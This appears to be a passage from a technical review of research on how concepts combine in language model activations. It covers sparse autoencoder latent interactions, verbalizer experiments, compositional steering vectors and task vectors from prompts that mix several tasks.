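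The learned products seem to capture more than how often latents occur together, since their strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with the frequency of joint activation. Koromilas and colleagues contrast this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's latents, but that isn't a fair baseline because covariance is calculated from joint activations.

Among the 10,000 most active latents, fewer than 1 per cent of pairs interacted noticeably. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of those pairs for how well the interaction matched a combination of the two meanings, and 12 per cent scored above 0.9. Besides "Starbucks", examples include "genetic" with "mod", for genetically modified trees, and "surgery" narrowed by a transgender context. Rating randomly matched pairs would show how often GPT-4o-mini gives a high score when the two meanings are not combined.

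Koromilas and colleagues also added the directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations as it generated text. When they added the directions for Canada and oil, GPT-2 completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". Across 27 such combinations and 324 prompts, adding the sum made the intended word more likely in 71 per cent of cases and less likely in only three. They present this as evidence for the learned interactions, but the vector they added was $a_i + a_j$, with no product term, so GPT-2's later layers turned the sum into a compound concept.

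That sum was also a poor match for the model's representation of the compound. The cosine between the sum and a direction estimated from sentences with and without the concept averaged 0.37, so the sum accounts for about 14 per cent of that direction's squared length. The estimate used 20 sentences of each kind, and noise in it probably lowers the cosine. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) lists "hot dog" among the expressions whose meaning isn't the sum of their parts, and such cases give reason to expect a gap of this kind.

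### Injecting two directions and asking for a description

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the later layers of Gemma-3-27B to describe any latent direction added at layer 16. They then added two directions at once, each at half the usual strength. The model described one direction as "exhaustion and fatigue", another as "deadlines and timeframes", and the two together as "deadlines and exhaustion". Directions for rivers and overflowing gave "river overflow", and directions for love and coffee gave "love of coffee".

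In these cases neither concept displaced the other, which counts against winner-take-all. The model also described a relation between the two, such as a river overflowing, although the sum contained no information about how they were related. The descriptions are weak evidence about whether the concepts added or averaged, because the experimenters halved each direction themselves and the descriptions change little with strength. Halving a single direction lowered the agreement with reference descriptions by only about two percentage points, so a description would probably mention both concepts even if each had lost half its strength inside the model.

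The examples are also selected, and they come from a model trained to produce descriptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) leaves less room for selection. It uses 573 word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, from a standard collection of analogies, and tests whether adding and subtracting activations gives the description that the analogy predicts.

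### Steering with several vectors

Researchers can steer what a model writes by adding vectors to its activations. They usually compute a steering vector as the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts, such as German and English texts. If concepts combine additively, adding a vector for German and a vector for brevity should produce short German answers.

Early results on combining steering vectors conflicted. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues added several vectors at one layer and found that the behaviours mostly disrupted each other. In 2025, Stolfo and colleagues had more success adding each vector at a separate layer. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues suspected that badly chosen layers and strengths explained the failures. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.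 Language vectors worked best in earlier layers and brevity vectors in middle ones. With each vector at its own best layer and strength, pairs worked together, but combinations of three worked only partly.

Kang and colleagues took the harmonic mean of separate scores for language, brevity and relevance, which penalises any vector that achieves its effect by weakening another's. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give 0.25 overall, whereas their ordinary mean is 0.63. Even so, a passing answer can be crude. In one of their successful examples, the answer to a question about vaccination and herd immunity is a few phrases of ungrammatical German that leave out herd immunity.

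Kang and colleagues also found that steering vectors were nearly at right angles, and that combining them became less reliable as the angle between them narrowed, as it did for language and brevity in later layers. Interference would explain this, since adding one overlapping vector also raises the activation along the other's direction above the strength tuned for it. But depth changed along with the angle, so depth could be the cause instead.

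When two vectors are added at separate layers, the second enters a stream that several layers have already altered in response to the first, so successful steering doesn't mean that the effects add within any one layer. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) deals with this dependence by training each vector's gate in the altered stream where the gate will later operate.

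*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) replaces steering vectors with input tokens learned for steering. Its additive baseline adds every vector at layer 10 with the same strength, a setting chosen for single behaviours. Kang and colleagues' reasoning suggests that plain addition is unlikely to work well under these conditions.

### Several tasks in one prompt

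A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed examples of several tasks in the same prompt. One prompt contained addition problems, with equal numbers answered in numerals, English, French and Spanish. Given "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B divided nearly all its probability unevenly among the four correct answers, assigning them 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11.

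A small GPT-2 trained on only one task per prompt did the same. When a prompt's examples were split evenly between two tasks, it gave each task's answer a probability of about 0.5. These figures can't show whether the model combines the tasks by addition, because the probabilities must sum to 1 however it combines them.

Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors, which are activation vectors that make the model perform a task when researchers insert them into a prompt without examples. In Llama-3 8B, the vector for a prompt that mixed examples of different tasks lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, at a point that reflected the mixture. The plot showing this has only two axes, chosen to separate the tasks, so it could miss departures from this pattern in other directions. Such departures do seem to exist, because inserting a weighted average of two task vectors produced both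 answers but gave more probability to irrelevant ones than a real mixed prompt did.

Wang and colleagues ran a more exact test, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. They summed the outputs of the attention heads that carry the task to the end of the prompt, which gave one vector per prompt. To get the vector for a single example, they stopped those heads from attending to the other examples. This is about as close to measuring "A alone" as anyone has come in a language model. They then fitted the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum of the vectors for its examples, using the same weight for a given position in every prompt. The average cosine similarity between fitted and measured vectors was at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5 per cent of the variance. Inserting the fitted vector into a prompt without examples produced most of the effect of inserting the measured one.

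Part of this follows from the architecture, since an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. The fitted weights can also be less than 1, so the result supports a weighted sum but doesn't distinguish addition from averaging. Most prompts illustrated a single task, so the experiment tests how evidence accumulates more than how different concepts combine.

The weight of each example depends on what else is in the prompt. Wang and colleagues included ambiguous examples, which fit more than one task. In one set of ten-example prompts, three examples were unambiguous. Together, those three received 32 per cent of the attention, about an equal share, when the examples could not exchange information, and 61 per cent when they could. The contributions still added up almost linearly, but a larger contribution from some examples meant a smaller one from others.

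Theoretical work describes the same pattern. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), the activation vector after a limited number of examples is a weighted average of the vectors for the possible tasks. Averaging makes sense if the weights reflect uncertainty about which task applies. The tasks are alternatives, whereas a dog and a car can appear in the same picture, so averaged task vectors are weak evidence about how models represent concepts that are present together.

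Xiong and colleagues report that models tend to continue with a single task after the first token, so the mixture rarely appears in the text they write. The generated text could cause this without any competition between task vectors. Once the model has begun its answer with an English word, that word is part of the input for every later token, and only one of the four tasks fits it.
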